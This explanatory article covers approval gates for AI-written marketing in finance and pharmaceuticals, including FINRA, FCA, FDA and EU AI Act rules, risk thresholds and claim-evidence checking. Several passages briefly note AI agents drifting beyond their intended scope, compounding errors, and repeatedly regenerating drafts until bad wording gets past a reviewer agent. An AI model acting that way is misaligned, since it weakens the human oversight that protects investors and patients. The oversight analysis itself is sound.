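# Approval gates for AI-written content in regulated industries, and what happens when a non-compliant claim is approved

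## What an approval gate is and what it is meant to stop

An approval gate is a step that holds a draft back from publication until a reviewer approves it. Firms in finance, medicine and other regulated fields use gates because the law restricts what their advertisements, emails and documents may claim, and because the firm is responsible for the wording no matter who wrote it. Gates existed before AI, but AI systems now write many of the drafts, in volumes that strain the people who used to read every one, and other AI systems have begun to do some of the checking.

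### The path of a draft

The content agent is the AI system that writes the draft. A second AI system, the reviewer agent, checks the draft against the rules and an evidence file, which contains the records that support each claim. It then passes the draft, rejects it or escalates it to a qualified person. The human approver is the named person whose decision releases the draft. In US brokerage this is normally a principal, someone registered as qualified to supervise and to approve communications. A publishing system then sends out the text, and the firm keeps an approval record as proof of who approved what, on which evidence and under which rules.

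For example, a content agent at an imaginary fund company might draft an advertisement stating that the fund "has paid 6% every year and your capital is protected", when the fund paid 6% in only three of the last five years and offers no guarantees.

Whether a reviewer agent catches that sentence depends a good deal on which requirements it is given. Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026), researchers at the US bank Capital One, describe one design in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*. Its first stage ranks a library of written requirements by how closely each matches the draft, and keeps only the closest. The second stage gives a language model the draft and one requirement at a time, and the model answers whether the draft violates that requirement and gives a reason. The first stage saves a lot of computing. The best version kept 50 of 460 requirements, and those 50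 included 89% of the relevant ones. But the second stage never checks the draft against the requirements that were left out, so the draft passes them by default.

The model in this design receives only the draft and the requirement. If the requirement restricts the word "protected", the model could flag the second half of the fund advertisement. It could not detect the two years in which the fund did not pay 6%, because it doesn't receive the payment history.

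Other designs give a grade instead of a verdict on each requirement. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes an agent built for Canadian and Quebec law. A language model scores a text between 0 and 1 and explains the score, and a score of 0.80 or lower triggers a series of corrective steps. The same model also edits the text and acts as the "case officer" who writes the summary for a human reviewer. If it misreads a rule when scoring, the summary may well repeat the mistake. Sometimes the software cannot parse the model's answer, and then there is no score. A firm that builds a gate on such an agent has to make sure the gate holds back any draft without a score.

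### What makes a claim non-compliant

A non-compliant claim is a statement or presentation that breaks the rules for its field, even if each word is true. The simplest kind is a false claim, such as "every year" or "protected" in the invented advertisement. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, the advertising rule of the organisation that oversees US brokerage firms, bars any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" claim. In Britain, "protected" could break the rules even for a fund with some real protection. Under guidance in the FCA's *COBS 4.2 Fair, clear and not misleading communications*, part of the UK financial regulator's handbook, firms should not call a feature "guaranteed", "protected" or "secure" unless the term can be a fair description and the firm explains, prominently enough, everything a reader needs to understand it.

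A claim can also be true but unsupported. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for investment advisers, published as *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) in the Federal Register, lists unsubstantiated statements of material fact separately from untrue ones. According to *SEC Risk Alert on Advisers Act Marketing Rule Compliance*, a summary by the law firm GRSM, an adviser must have a reasonable basis for believing it will be able to substantiate the statement. An adviser that advertised "6% in three of the last five years" without payment records to support it would have a problem even though the figure is right.

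One-sided claims are harder to catch because they pass a fact check. GRSM lists two forms: presenting benefits without fair treatment of the risks, and choosing performance results or time periods unfairly. If the content agent corrects its sentence by naming only the three good years, the sentence is true but still misleads the reader about the fund.

A similar problem is a claim that lacks a required warning, but here the rule names the missing content, so a reviewer can look for it. Under the FCA's guidance, a promotion for a product that puts the client's capital at risk should make that clear. The FDA, the US drug regulator, summarizes the law as requiring drug advertisements to include major side effects and contraindications. Purpura and colleagues give an example from banking, where a firm that advertises a temporarily waived account fee must also state the date on which the fee starts.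 Including the warning may not be enough. FINRA allows information in a footnote only where placing it there does not hinder an investor's understanding.

Whether a claim is compliant can depend on who receives it. In October 2026 the SEC approved a change to FINRA's rule that lets brokerage firms show projected performance and targeted returns, which the rule had previously banned outside a few narrow settings. Almazora (2026) reports in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that the permission covers investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate such figures, and generally not a mass audience or the general retail public. The same page of targeted returns can therefore be acceptable in a mailing to pension funds and a violation on the firm's public website. A reviewer agent must be given the intended audience as well as the text. It also needs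 the current rules, since an agent using September's version would reject the pension fund mailing too.

The last kind is misleading as a whole. Regulators judge the overall impression a reasonable reader takes from the entire piece, which US drug regulators call the net impression. Under SEC Rule 156 on the sales literature of investment funds, reproduced by FindLaw, a statement can mislead because of other statements made alongside it, missing explanations, or general economic conditions. The rule specifically mentions claims about the security of capital and portrayals of past gains that imply they will be repeated. The invented advertisement does both, and each claim makes the other more misleading, because regular 6% payments with protected capital sound like a savings account.

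An advertisement's visuals, as well as its words, shape the impression it gives. The law firm AGG (2026) describes FDA objections to an advertisement for a schizophrenia drug. The advertisement invited patients who "still have symptoms" to ask about the drug. In the agency's view, this could imply that the drug works in people whose illness had not responded to earlier treatment, which its trials did not support. The agency also alleged that fast-paced visuals distracted viewers from the required risk information. A reviewer agent that reads only the script would miss the problem with the visuals.

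One sentence can belong to several of these kinds, but it helps to separate them because a reviewer needs payment records to find one, a distribution list to find another and the finished video to find a third.

### Who reviews what

Firms arrange the reviewers in three common ways. In the oldest, a person reviews everything. FINRA's rule requires roughly this for communications that reach more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, with some exceptions. A named person is responsible for each communication in that category, and a competent reviewer can weigh context that no written requirement covers. Violations still get through. Firms filed 172,898 communications after first use between 2023 and 2025, and FINRA staff found 10% of them non-compliant, though a principal should have approved every one. The arrangement is also slow. In *AI marketing adoption gap costs financial firms revenue*,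 Randall (2026) reports research by the consultancy Cornerstone Advisors in which compliance bottlenecks stalled campaigns until weeks after the customer opportunity had closed.

In the second arrangement, the reviewer agent screens content and a person decides whether to approve it. Microsoft's *Using AI Agents to build a compliance check agent* describes an agent that flags non-compliant marketing content before publication and suggests corrections. Aproove, a maker of approval software, offers agents that point out risks to reviewers but do not approve, reject or override anything. A good screening agent can catch a missing warning that a tired reader would overlook, but a non-compliant claim that both miss will still get through. Screening also introduces a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when one should question it.

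*Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a system for scientific manuscripts in which the AI reviewer's output counts only as decision support. The human owner of the manuscript must override it when, for example, it misrepresents a cited source or approves an unsupported claim. The owner can only notice an unsupported claim by checking the evidence, which is the work the AI reviewer was supposed to save. A human approver who sees a green tick beside "has paid 6% every year" and does not open the payment history adds little beyond a signature. In *The Evolution of AI Compliance*, a case study of a banking group that introduced an AI compliance assistant, Höhener (2026) lists blurred accountability and the loss of contextual judgment among the resulting tensions.

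The third arrangement lets the agent approve low-risk items alone and sends the rest to people. Vendors are also moving this way. *How pharma companies build agent-enabled commercial models with AWS* (Walton, Mansfield and Jorgenson, 2026), from the consultancy PwC, presents a product for drug companies in which agents write the content, run the regulatory checks, send exceptions to human reviewers and deliver the approved material. EY and Adobe offer a system that enforces brand guidelines autonomously and streamlines approvals.

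In July, FINRA (2026) proposed dropping the requirement that a principal approve each retail communication before use. Firms would instead set written procedures for deciding which categories need that approval. Commenters had told FINRA that the current requirement is a poor fit for extensive use of AI to review or approve communications. Firms would consider, among other things, how complex the product is, who prepared the communication, whether it is tailored to a particular audience and whether it contains performance data. The content standards would not change, and firms would remain responsible for meeting them.

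Sorting items by risk gives people time for the hard cases, but a non-compliant claim in an item marked low-risk goes out with no person having read it. A mistake about risk is therefore as bad as a mistake about the claim. The invented advertisement quotes a return, so any sensible procedure would send it to a person. If it were reworded as "dependable income, year after year", it would contain no figure to trigger the sorting, but the reader would take away much the same message. Another concern is who answers for the result. *Paper Pilot* warns that when one language model writes a claim and another approves it, the process "may appear reviewed while still lacking independent human accountability".

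### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

A gate can fail by approving a non-compliant draft or by rejecting a compliant one. A wrong approval harms the public first, because investors may act on false or misleading information before anyone corrects it. In its proposal, FINRA cites that harm as well as the enforcement actions and remediation costs the firm can then face. The firm does not always have to cover the customer's loss, though. In Britain, if the firm took reasonable steps to comply with the FCA's rule that communications be fair, clear and not misleading, a breach gives the customer no right to sue for damages under the usual section of the financial services statute.

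A wrong rejection mostly wastes the firm's time and loses it sales. Customers also lose out, since accurate marketing helps investors find products that suit them and can tell patients about treatments. These losses are easy to overlook when software writes the drafts, because a content agent will typically produce another version of a sound draft that a human copywriter would probably defend. Each new version is another chance for bad wording to get past the reviewer.

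How strict an approval gate should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a draft is non-compliant, *A* the harm from a wrong approval and *R* the harm from a wrong rejection. Approving the draft does *pA* of harm on average and stopping it does (1 − *p*)*R*, so the gate should stop the draft when *p* is greater than *R*/(*A* + *R*). If a wrong approval does 20 times the harm of a wrong rejection, the gate should stop any draft with more than a 1-in-21 chance, or about 5%, of being non-compliant. If the firm counts only its own expected fines and repairs, and these come to 4 times *R*, its threshold rises to 1 in 5. It then approves drafts with a risk between 5% and 20%, and its customers bear the harm it left out. These numbers are made up, but any firm that ignores its customers' losses will set too lenient a gate. The firm also can't simply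 use a reviewer agent's score as *p*. The 0.80 in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* is a cut-off on a grade assigned by a language model, not a measured probability.

Three rates describe a gate's errors. The detection rate is the share of non-compliant drafts that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of compliant drafts that the reviewer stops. The escape rate is the share of approved items that are non-compliant. It depends on the content agent as well as the reviewer, because at the same detection rate, a gate lets more violations through when more of the drafts that reach it are non-compliant.

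## Deciding which outputs need approval before publication

The law requires a person to approve some outputs before publication, however risky the firm considers them. The firm must decide which other outputs need approval. US brokerage has the clearest legal requirement.

### What the brokerage rule requires now

FINRA Rule 2210 requires an "appropriately qualified" principal to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. A retail communication is one that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Retail investors are everyone except institutions such as government bodies, large employee benefit plans and other brokerage firms.

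Whether a principal is qualified to approve a draft depends on the product. For example, FINRA says in its published answers to questions about the rule that a principal registered only for mutual funds and variable insurance products can't approve an advertisement for a business development company, a kind of fund that makes loans outside the banking system. A gate therefore has to match each draft to a principal with the right registration. A reviewer agent can read the draft first, but it can't approve it, since only a person can register as a principal.

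Several kinds of retail communication need no prior approval. The broadest exception covers anything that makes no financial or investment recommendation and doesn't promote the firm's products or services. FINRA's examples include a commentary on the day's market moves and a factual explanation of retirement accounts. A notice telling members of a retirement plan that one fund will replace another also normally qualifies, but if the firm adds a headline promoting the new fund, FINRA treats the notice as promotional and the firm must file it. A content agent told to make the notice engaging might well add such a headline.

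Posts on interactive online forums, where people converse in real time, are also exempt. Under both exceptions, the firm must still supervise the material as it does ordinary correspondence. A firm can also reuse a communication that another firm has filed, provided FINRA has replied that it appears consistent with the standards and the firm doesn't materially alter it. If a content agent paraphrases the piece, the firm could lose that exception. A supervisory analyst, who holds a different registration, can approve research reports in the principal's place.

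Messages to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days count as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve in advance. For communications to institutions alone, the firm writes its own review procedures. The firm must treat even a document marked "institutional" as retail if it has reason to believe that the recipient will pass the document on to retail investors. If it learns that an institution has been forwarding documents to retail investors, it must treat later documents sent to that institution as retail until it reasonably concludes that the forwarding has stopped.

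According to FINRA, chatbot replies can be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on what they contain and how many people receive them. If a chatbot recommends a security to a retail customer, an SEC rule on acting in the customer's best interest also applies. One reply to one customer's question is normally correspondence. The classification is less clear when a chatbot gives 400 customers nearly the same answer about a fund in one month, or when a content agent writes 400 personal emails that share three sentences about it. FINRA's answer on chatbots contains no test for when near-identical messages become a single communication. A cautious firm would have a principal approve the shared wording and let the agent vary only the rest.

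FINRA itself acts as an approval gate for a few communications. During its first year of membership, a firm must file its public advertising at least ten business days before first use. The same waiting period applies to advertisements that rank funds in categories the firm created, and to those for security futures (contracts to buy or sell shares later at a set price). The firm must hold these back until it has made any changes FINRA specifies.

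### The proposal to let firms choose

Regulatory Notice 26-14, which FINRA published on July 9, 2026, contains the proposal to replace the general requirement of prior approval with each firm's own written procedures. These would have to be reasonably designed to keep communications within the content standards, and firms would consider at least eight factors in writing them:

1. how complex the product or service is, and how familiar the firm is with it;
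2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including anyone paid to contribute and anyone who endorses or approves the content;
3. whether it makes a recommendation or promotes a product or service;
4. whether the product comes from an affiliate or another third party;
5. whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or individual;
6. whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons;
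7. the medium and the method of distribution;
8. any history of problems that the firm's own reviews or a regulator's have found.

The proposal doesn't weight the factors, and some of them could either raise or lower the risk. An email tailored to one customer's savings might be safer because it fits her circumstances, or riskier because she will read it as advice. Two firms could apply the list in good faith and disagree on whether the same email needs approval before publication.

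A firm that doesn't review everything before use would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, monitor whether people follow the procedures, and act when they don't. It would also have to keep evidence of all this and show it to FINRA on request. These duties closely follow the ones that already apply to institutional communications, so many firms have experience with them. The training duty applies to people, but FINRA also expects firms to vet, test and monitor AI tools. A firm that lets a content agent write unreviewed material would need to do both.

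The proposal would also drop the distinction between static and interactive posts on social media. Current guidance requires prior approval for static posts but not interactive ones, though a single post can be both if only its author can edit it and anyone can comment on it. A qualified principal would still have to review research reports for retail investors before use. Firms could also continue to approve everything in advance if they found that cheaper or better suited to their business.

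Comments on FINRA's Notice 26-14 closed on September 11, and the current requirement remains in force. The notice is a request for comment that comes before any filing with the SEC, which must approve changes to FINRA rules. In October the SEC approved a separate change on projected performance. FINRA had filed that change on February 10, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*, and amended it on June 30, so approval took about eight months from filing. At that pace, even if FINRA files the July proposal promptly, principals would still be approving retail communications well into 2027.

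Under the October change, a brokerage firm that wants to show projections must have written policies for matching them to an audience whose finances and goals make them relevant. It must also explain the assumptions and risks and keep records of where each figure came from. A lawyer Almazora interviewed expects this to be hardest for firms with no investment advisory business, because they will have to work out for the first time which retail investors should receive such material.

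In its oversight report for 2027, FINRA treats AI agents that act with little or no human validation as an emerging risk, partly because they can drift beyond their intended scope and compound their own errors (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). It suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, logging their activity in detail and making clear who can shut them down. A firm that hopes to use the July proposal to let agents release advertising unsupervised should probably read the two documents together.

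### The arguments over the change

Supporters of the proposal usually cite the volume of AI-written drafts. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Mannello, a senior advertising principal at the brokerage firm Osaic, writes in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that, in his experience, the current rule often demands the same level of review for communications with very different levels of risk. He would concentrate review on recommendations, performance information, complex products and promotional claims. The American Securities Association, a trade group, also applauded the proposal, according to Targeted News Service.

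The evidence on volume is too thin to settle whether principals are overwhelmed. ICFDT (2026), a body that certifies derivatives professionals, supports the change and cites the number of communications that firms file with FINRA. But FINRA's own analysis found a median of eight filings per firm over three years, few enough for a principal to read. The average was 299, so a few firms file far more. Filings also exclude most social media posts and other communications that firms need not submit, which may contain most of the AI text. ICFDT also objects that the rule gives a scheduled market commentary the same attention as a solicitation for a complex product, but a commentary that promotes nothing is already exempt.

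A better argument is that the current rule sorts content by the wrong criteria. A post's format, static or interactive, is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. FINRA gives the example of a paid financial influencer, who may be unqualified or have a conflict of interest in either format. AI makes the sorting harder, because the firm has to know how widely a text will spread and whether it amounts to a recommendation before it knows which standard applies. If a principal must read every draft anyway, a good reviewer agent saves the firm little time.

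However, a firm can't sort communications by risk without knowing what they contain. Collins, who generally supports the proposal, points out that retaining communications is not the same as reviewing them. He asks whether a firm whose employee produces large numbers of podcasts, videos or AI-written pieces must review every one to decide how risky it is, or may rely on a documented sample. If samples are allowed, he asks how FINRA would judge whether the review programme is good enough. The proposal answers neither question, and without answers a firm could spend most of the time it saved on approval deciding which communications need approval.

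Under FINRA's proposal, a reviewer agent could do the sorting, and large firms would probably use one. The agent would then decide which drafts no person sees. FINRA acknowledges that the proposal may reduce oversight of some communications but expects no material loss of investor protection, because the content standards and the firm's responsibility would remain. That is reasonable if the sorting works, but the notice includes no test of how well firms or their agents sort.

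Investor advocates have raised related objections in letters about proposals other than Notice 26-14. NASAA (2025), the association of state securities regulators, warned in an earlier FINRA consultation that AI systems can produce false or misleading information, and that firms could cause significant unintended harm if they don't fully understand, vet and test new technology. NASAA also said it could not support the projections change without stronger safeguards for retail investors. PIABA, whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, opposed that change outright, arguing that projections of future returns are inherently misleading in most circumstances. NASAA's warning about untested AI applies with more force to Notice 26-14, because the July proposal would remove human review from some AI-written text.

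ICFDT's most useful point concerns the second factor, the preparer's qualifications. A firm can check the record of a person who writes an advertisement, but an AI-written one is the product of a model, a prompt, a template and a validation step. ICFDT expects that firms will apply the factor to "whoever pressed the button". It asks FINRA to state that for machine-generated communications the factor applies to the reviewer of record, the individual who performed or supervised the validation, and that firms should record who that was. It also proposes giving more weight to qualifications that an independent body can confirm and withdraw. ICFDT discloses that it sells such qualifications, but its request about the reviewer doesn't depend on them.

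The request is hard to apply because a firm would use the factors to decide whether a draft needs a reviewer, and the draft may not have one yet. For material that skips prior approval, the firm can assess only the person who tested the AI tool and supervises it. FINRA's notice already allows firms to consider that person's qualifications. Requiring them to do so would stop a firm from justifying light review by citing the experience of a marketing manager who only wrote a one-line prompt.

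### How other regimes draw the line

US drug law tightly restricts what advertisements can say but rarely requires the FDA to approve them before publication. Section 502(n) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires advertisements to state side effects and contraindications, but it also bars the FDA from issuing regulations that require prior approval of an advertisement's content, except in extraordinary circumstances. FDA regulations ordinarily require a company to submit promotional material when it first uses it. If the FDA approved the drug on an accelerated timetable, the company must normally submit material earlier. Once such a drug has been on the market for 120 days, the material is due at least 30 days before use. Early submission gives the FDA a chance to object, but the agency doesn't approve the text.

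The statute also doesn't require anyone inside the company to approve an advertisement. Drug companies have added that step themselves, usually through a committee of medical, legal and regulatory reviewers. The medical reviewer compares claims with the clinical studies. The regulatory reviewer compares them with the drug's approved labelling and the FDA's past objections, and the lawyer looks for other legal exposure. Because only company policy requires the committee, a drug company could lawfully let a reviewer agent release some advertisements on its own, which a US brokerage firm can't do with its retail advertising today. The content rules would still apply, and the company would have given up the only check that normally happens before patients see the material.

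In Britain, whether a financial promotion needs approval depends on who communicates it. Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars a person acting in the course of business from communicating an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, unless that person is authorised or an authorised person has approved the content. Some promotions are exempt. If the invented fund company from the previous section were authorised, it could publish its own advertisement without section 21 approval, although the advertisement would still have to be fair, clear and not misleading. An unauthorised start-up promoting the same fund would need an authorised firm to approve the wording first.

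Since February 2024, an authorised firm has generally needed specific permission from the FCA to approve promotions for unauthorised businesses, with exceptions such as promotions by companies in its own group. The firm must confirm that the promotion complies with the FCA's rules, and must withdraw its approval if it learns that the promotion no longer does. Section 21 doesn't require a named individual to approve, so it leaves more room than FINRA's rule for an AI system to do the checking. The authorised firm must still give the approval, and a software vendor's compliance score doesn't count as approval. The approval covers specific content, so if the start-up's content agent rewrites the advertisement afterwards, the start-up may be communicating something that no authorised firm has approved, which is a criminal offence.

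The EU AI Act's human oversight rule applies only to high-risk AI systems, though people often cite it as a general requirement. Article 14 requires these systems to be built so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to override the output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance for individuals, and placing targeted job advertisements, but not writing advertisements for funds or drugs. A bank could therefore need Article 14 oversight for the system that decides who gets a loan but not for the one that writes the loan's advertising.

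Article 50(4) requires an organisation that uses AI to generate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that the text is artificial. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. An ordinary product advertisement is probably not covered, but a bank's public explainer on a pension reform could be. If it is, approval by a human would remove the need for a label, but approval by a reviewer agent alone would not. The exemption has no bearing on whether the explainer's claims are accurate or lawful.

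The two articles also take effect on different dates. The Act set August 2, 2026 for both, and the disclosure duty for text has applied since then. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for the listed high-risk uses, including Article 14, to December 2, 2027. National and EU rules on advertising, financial products and medicines apply regardless of either date.

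### Sorting outputs by risk

When the law leaves the choice open, a firm usually chooses between requiring approval before publication and reviewing the item afterward. Requiring approval can prevent harm that would occur before the later review. Let *q* be the probability that a draft is non-compliant after the reviewer agent has passed it, *d* the share of such drafts that a person would catch, and *A* the harm from a wrong approval, as before. Let *s* be the share of that harm that occurs before a later review would catch the problem. If the person is equally likely to catch a problem at either time, requiring approval prevents an extra *qdAs* of harm per draft on average. It is worthwhile when that exceeds the extra cost of reviewing first, including the cost of delay.

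Suppose 2% of drafts are non-compliant, a reviewer catches 70% of those, and each one published does $50,000 of harm. A marketing email does most of its harm within a day or two and can't be recalled, so *s*, the share of harm done before a post-publication review, might be 0.9. Prior approval would then prevent an extra $630 of harm per email, which would justify quite a lot of delay. For a web page that stays up for a year with steady traffic and is reviewed within a week, *s* is about 0.02, and prior approval prevents only an extra $14 of harm.

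The result for the web page assumes that someone reads every page. If the firm samples one page in ten, nine in ten of the flawed pages stay up all year. The average *s* rises to about 0.9, and approving first has almost the same benefit as it does for the email. The firm might still prefer sampling because it saves most of the reading, but it should count the harm from unread pages when it compares the two approaches. These figures are invented, and in practice *q* and *d* are hard to know. That is a reason to start with more prior approval than seems necessary and relax it as evidence comes in.

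Here is how this might work for five outputs from two fictional US companies, the fund company and a drug company.

The first is an advertisement for the fund on its public website, distributed by a brokerage firm. It needs prior approval under the current rule, and under the July proposal the product promotion and the performance figures would both be reasons to keep that approval. The reworded claim, "dependable income, year after year", should also get prior approval, even though it contains no number. The firm can ensure this by requiring approval for any draft that promotes a product or includes performance figures.

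The second is a daily market commentary that the brokerage firm emails to 20,000 customers. Later review is enough, and the current rule permits it as long as the commentary makes no recommendation and promotes nothing. The firm can't recall the email, so *s* is high, but *q* and *A* should be low. A commentary that waits a day for approval is also worthless. The reviewer agent should check every edition for mentions of the firm's own products and for any suggestion to buy or sell. If it finds either, or can't tell, a principal should read that edition before it goes out.

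A chatbot's reply to a customer who asks when the next fund payment is due can also be sent before it is reviewed, because it is a factual answer to one person and the chatbot can take the date from the firm's records. The firm should limit the chatbot to such questions and have people review a sample of its conversations and every one that leads to a complaint. If the customer asks whether to move her pension into the fund, the chatbot should pass her to a qualified person, because an answer could be a recommendation and she may act on it before anyone reviews it.

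Suppose a drug company's content agent drafts an email to doctors about new trial results. US law doesn't generally require prior approval, but the company's medical, legal and regulatory committee should approve the email anyway. A misleading summary of the trial could change what doctors prescribe, and a later correction won't reach everyone who read the original. The summary also needs a reviewer who understands the trial's design. To save the committee's time, the company could let the agent reuse paragraphs already approved. The committee would then review the new wording and the email as a whole, without rechecking each reused paragraph.

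AI should not draft the last output, a patient's testimonial for the drug's website. A testimonial reports a real person's experience, so one that a content agent makes up is false however carefully the committee reviews it. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 also bans fake consumer testimonials, including AI-generated ones. An employee should collect the patient's own words, and the committee still has to decide whether those words imply more than the drug's trials support. The reviewer agent can compare the quotation on the web page with the statement the patient signed.

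## Checking the claims, the evidence and the overall impression

A draft that needs approval should go through the same checks in the same order, whether a reviewer agent or a person does them.

1. Split the draft into single claims. One sentence can contain several, and a headline or a picture can imply others that no sentence states.
2. Attach each claim to its source in the firm's own records, such as a payment history, a prospectus or a trial report.
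3. Test whether the source supports the claim as worded. "Paid 6%" and "paid 6% every year" need different evidence.
4. Test the claim against the rules, even if the source fully supports it.
5. List the warnings that the rules require for this product and audience, and find each one in the draft.
6. Read the whole piece as its audience would, with its layout, pictures and sound.

Here is what the first five steps find in the fund company's invented advertisement.

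| Claim | Source | Does the source support the wording? | Problem under the rules | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "has paid 6% every year" | Payment history | No. The fund paid 6% in three of the last five years | False | Give all five years |
| "your capital is protected" | Prospectus | No. The fund offers no guarantee | False and promissory | Delete |
| Implied: the fund will go on paying 6% | None possible | No | Suggests that past gains will be repeated | Remove the suggestion of a pattern |
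| Implied: the fund is as safe as a savings account | Prospectus, section on risks | No. The prospectus contradicts it | Misleading | Delete the wording that creates it |
| Missing: past performance is no guarantee, and investors can lose money | Prospectus | Not applicable | Lacks required warnings | Add them beside the figures |

The implied claims take the most skill, because the reviewer has to write them down before anyone can check them.

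Suppose the content agent now writes: "The fund paid 6% in three of the last five years, 3% in one and nothing in the other. Past performance does not guarantee future results, and you may lose money." Each claim has a source, and the warnings are included. Then a designer sets "6%" in very large type over a photograph of a retired couple on a sailing boat, with everything else in small print underneath. In step 6, the reviewer should notice that someone glancing at the page will conclude that the fund pays 6% and can support a comfortable retirement. The reviewer takes these two new implied claims back to step 2 and finds no source for either.

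### Matching claims to records

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes Walker, an AI agent that carries out the first three steps on replies written by a bank's human support staff. It splits each reply into single factual claims, looks for each one in the bank's documents and customer records, and labels it as supported, partially supported or not found. Walker found full support for 74.8% of 8,680 claims. Most of the rest were probably not mistakes. A manual review suggested that the staff had been wrong in at most about 5% of the examples inspected, and about half of the unsupported claims depended on missing or incomplete customer records.

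A "not found" label is therefore a good reason to hold a draft but weak evidence that the claim is false. In a test on 100 examples, Walker found 90% of the gaps in the evidence, but a third of its flags were wrong. Its developers accepted these false alarms so that it would miss fewer gaps, which is probably the right choice for an approval gate too.

Someone then has to supply the missing record or drop the claim. In one case, Walker could find no support for a statement that a customer's status updates within 96 hours, and an editor added the 96-hour rule to the bank's documents. This is sound practice if the editor confirms the rule with the people who run the process. If a marketing team adds a statement to the evidence file just to support an advertisement, the check becomes circular.

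A real source may also fail to support the claim. Several examples come from the FDA's untitled letters, in which the agency tells a drug company that a promotion is false or misleading and asks it to respond within 15 working days. The law firm Covington summarises one from March 2026 about a patient brochure for the cancer drug Alymsys. The brochure stated that "most side effects will resolve over time" and cited a general American Cancer Society article on targeted therapy. The FDA objected that the article does not support the claim for Alymsys, which can cause serious and occasionally fatal reactions. A reviewer would have caught this by opening the article, but not by only checking that the sentence had a citation.

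The website for Niktimvo, a drug for a complication of transplants, stated that 75% of people, 59 out of 79, "experienced a response". The figures were right, but all 59 responses were partial, and the FDA objected that the wording implied complete ones. The page defined both terms, but the FDA considered this insufficient. A sentence-by-sentence check would pass this claim unless the reviewer asked what a patient understands by "response".

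### Approved-claims libraries

Firms that publish a lot of similar material often keep an approved-claims library of wordings they have already reviewed. The content agent can reuse these wordings, and the reviewer agent can recognise them without checking them again. A useful entry contains the exact wording, its source, the audiences it suits, the warnings that must appear with it, the approver's name and the next review date. The approval can carry over to a sentence in a draft only if the sentence is identical to the entry, and the reviewer should treat any variation as a new claim.

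That rule matters because leaving out a few words can change what a drug appears to do. In July 2026 the FDA objected to emails in which Sanofi told health professionals that Beyfortus, an injection that protects infants against the respiratory virus RSV, helps prevent "RSV disease". The FDA had approved it to prevent RSV *lower respiratory tract* disease, and thought the shorter phrase suggested protection against upper airway infections as well. The emails also gave the full approved use under its own heading, below the claims, so a reviewer agent that merely searched for the approved phrase would have found it and passed the draft. A sentence-by-sentence check would have caught the problem if it required the approved phrase every time.

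A claim can also become false after it enters the library. BioCorRx, which sells Lucemyra, described it on the drug's homepage as "the only FDA-approved, non-opioid medicine" shown to relieve the symptoms of opioid withdrawal. In a letter dated March 27, 2026, the FDA pointed out that other products with the same active ingredient, lofexidine, are also approved for those symptoms. The claim was probably true in 2018, when Lucemyra became the first non-opioid drug approved for this purpose. A sentence-by-sentence check would have caught the error only by comparing the claim with a current list of approved drugs, because BioCorRx's own trial data could not have shown what competitors had since brought to market. Claims containing "only", "first" or "most" therefore need early review dates and a source outside the firm.

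A regulator can object to old material even if neither the product nor its competitors have changed. On July 13, 2026, the FDA objected to a video in which patients praised the TOBI Podhaler, an inhaler for cystic fibrosis, because they could use it "in the car" or "anywhere". The video's reference number suggests it had been in use since 2022. According to AGG's *(My FDA, Just Wrote Me) A Letter*, the approved instructions have 23 steps, and a user who leaves a capsule partly full may get too small a dose. A reviewer could have caught the claim by comparing the patients' words with the instructions.

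Even if every sentence in a library is approved and up to date, a combination of them can be non-compliant. Covington describes emails to doctors about Sucraid, a drug for a rare enzyme deficiency. The emails asked whether the doctors had patients with unresolved "IBS-like symptoms" (IBS is irritable bowel syndrome) and then introduced the drug. The FDA objected that this implied Sucraid could treat IBS, for which it isn't approved. The question contains no claim about the drug, so a firm could easily approve it separately. A content agent that assembles emails from approved parts can produce many such pairings.

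### Why a supported claim can still break a rule

A claim can match its source exactly and still be one the firm must not make. The bank that Stoianov and colleagues studied pays customers a bonus for inviting friends, and its rules forbid the support agent from telling a friend how much the inviter will receive. The agent can see that amount in the bank's records. If it tells the friend, the statement matches the records, so a check against the evidence would approve it.

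The researchers therefore added a separate check, the "rulebook gate", while training the agent. A language model receives the written rules, the conversation, the customer's records and several candidate answers, and checks the answers for broken rules whether or not the evidence supports their statements. It gives each answer a score, *g*, which is higher the better the answer follows the rules. The training software then multiplies the answer's reward by 0.4 + 0.6*g*, so a fully compliant answer (*g* = 1) keeps its whole reward and an answer with *g* = 0 keeps 40%. For example, if *g* is 0.5, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.63.

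After this change, the share of answers that another AI judge flagged for unsupported claims, distorted evidence or broken rules fell from 26.7% to 17.2%. The agent also gave written answers to more requests, 79.8% instead of 70.0%, so the improvement did not come from answering less. The share of its responses that addressed the customer's need fell by about one percentage point.

The rulebook gate influenced how the agent learned to write but did not hold back individual answers, so a firm can't use the result to estimate how many violations the same check would stop before publication. The finished agent's remaining errors are a better argument for a separate rule check. The judge flagged only 0.8% of its answers for facts not in the evidence, but 6.3% for broken rules.

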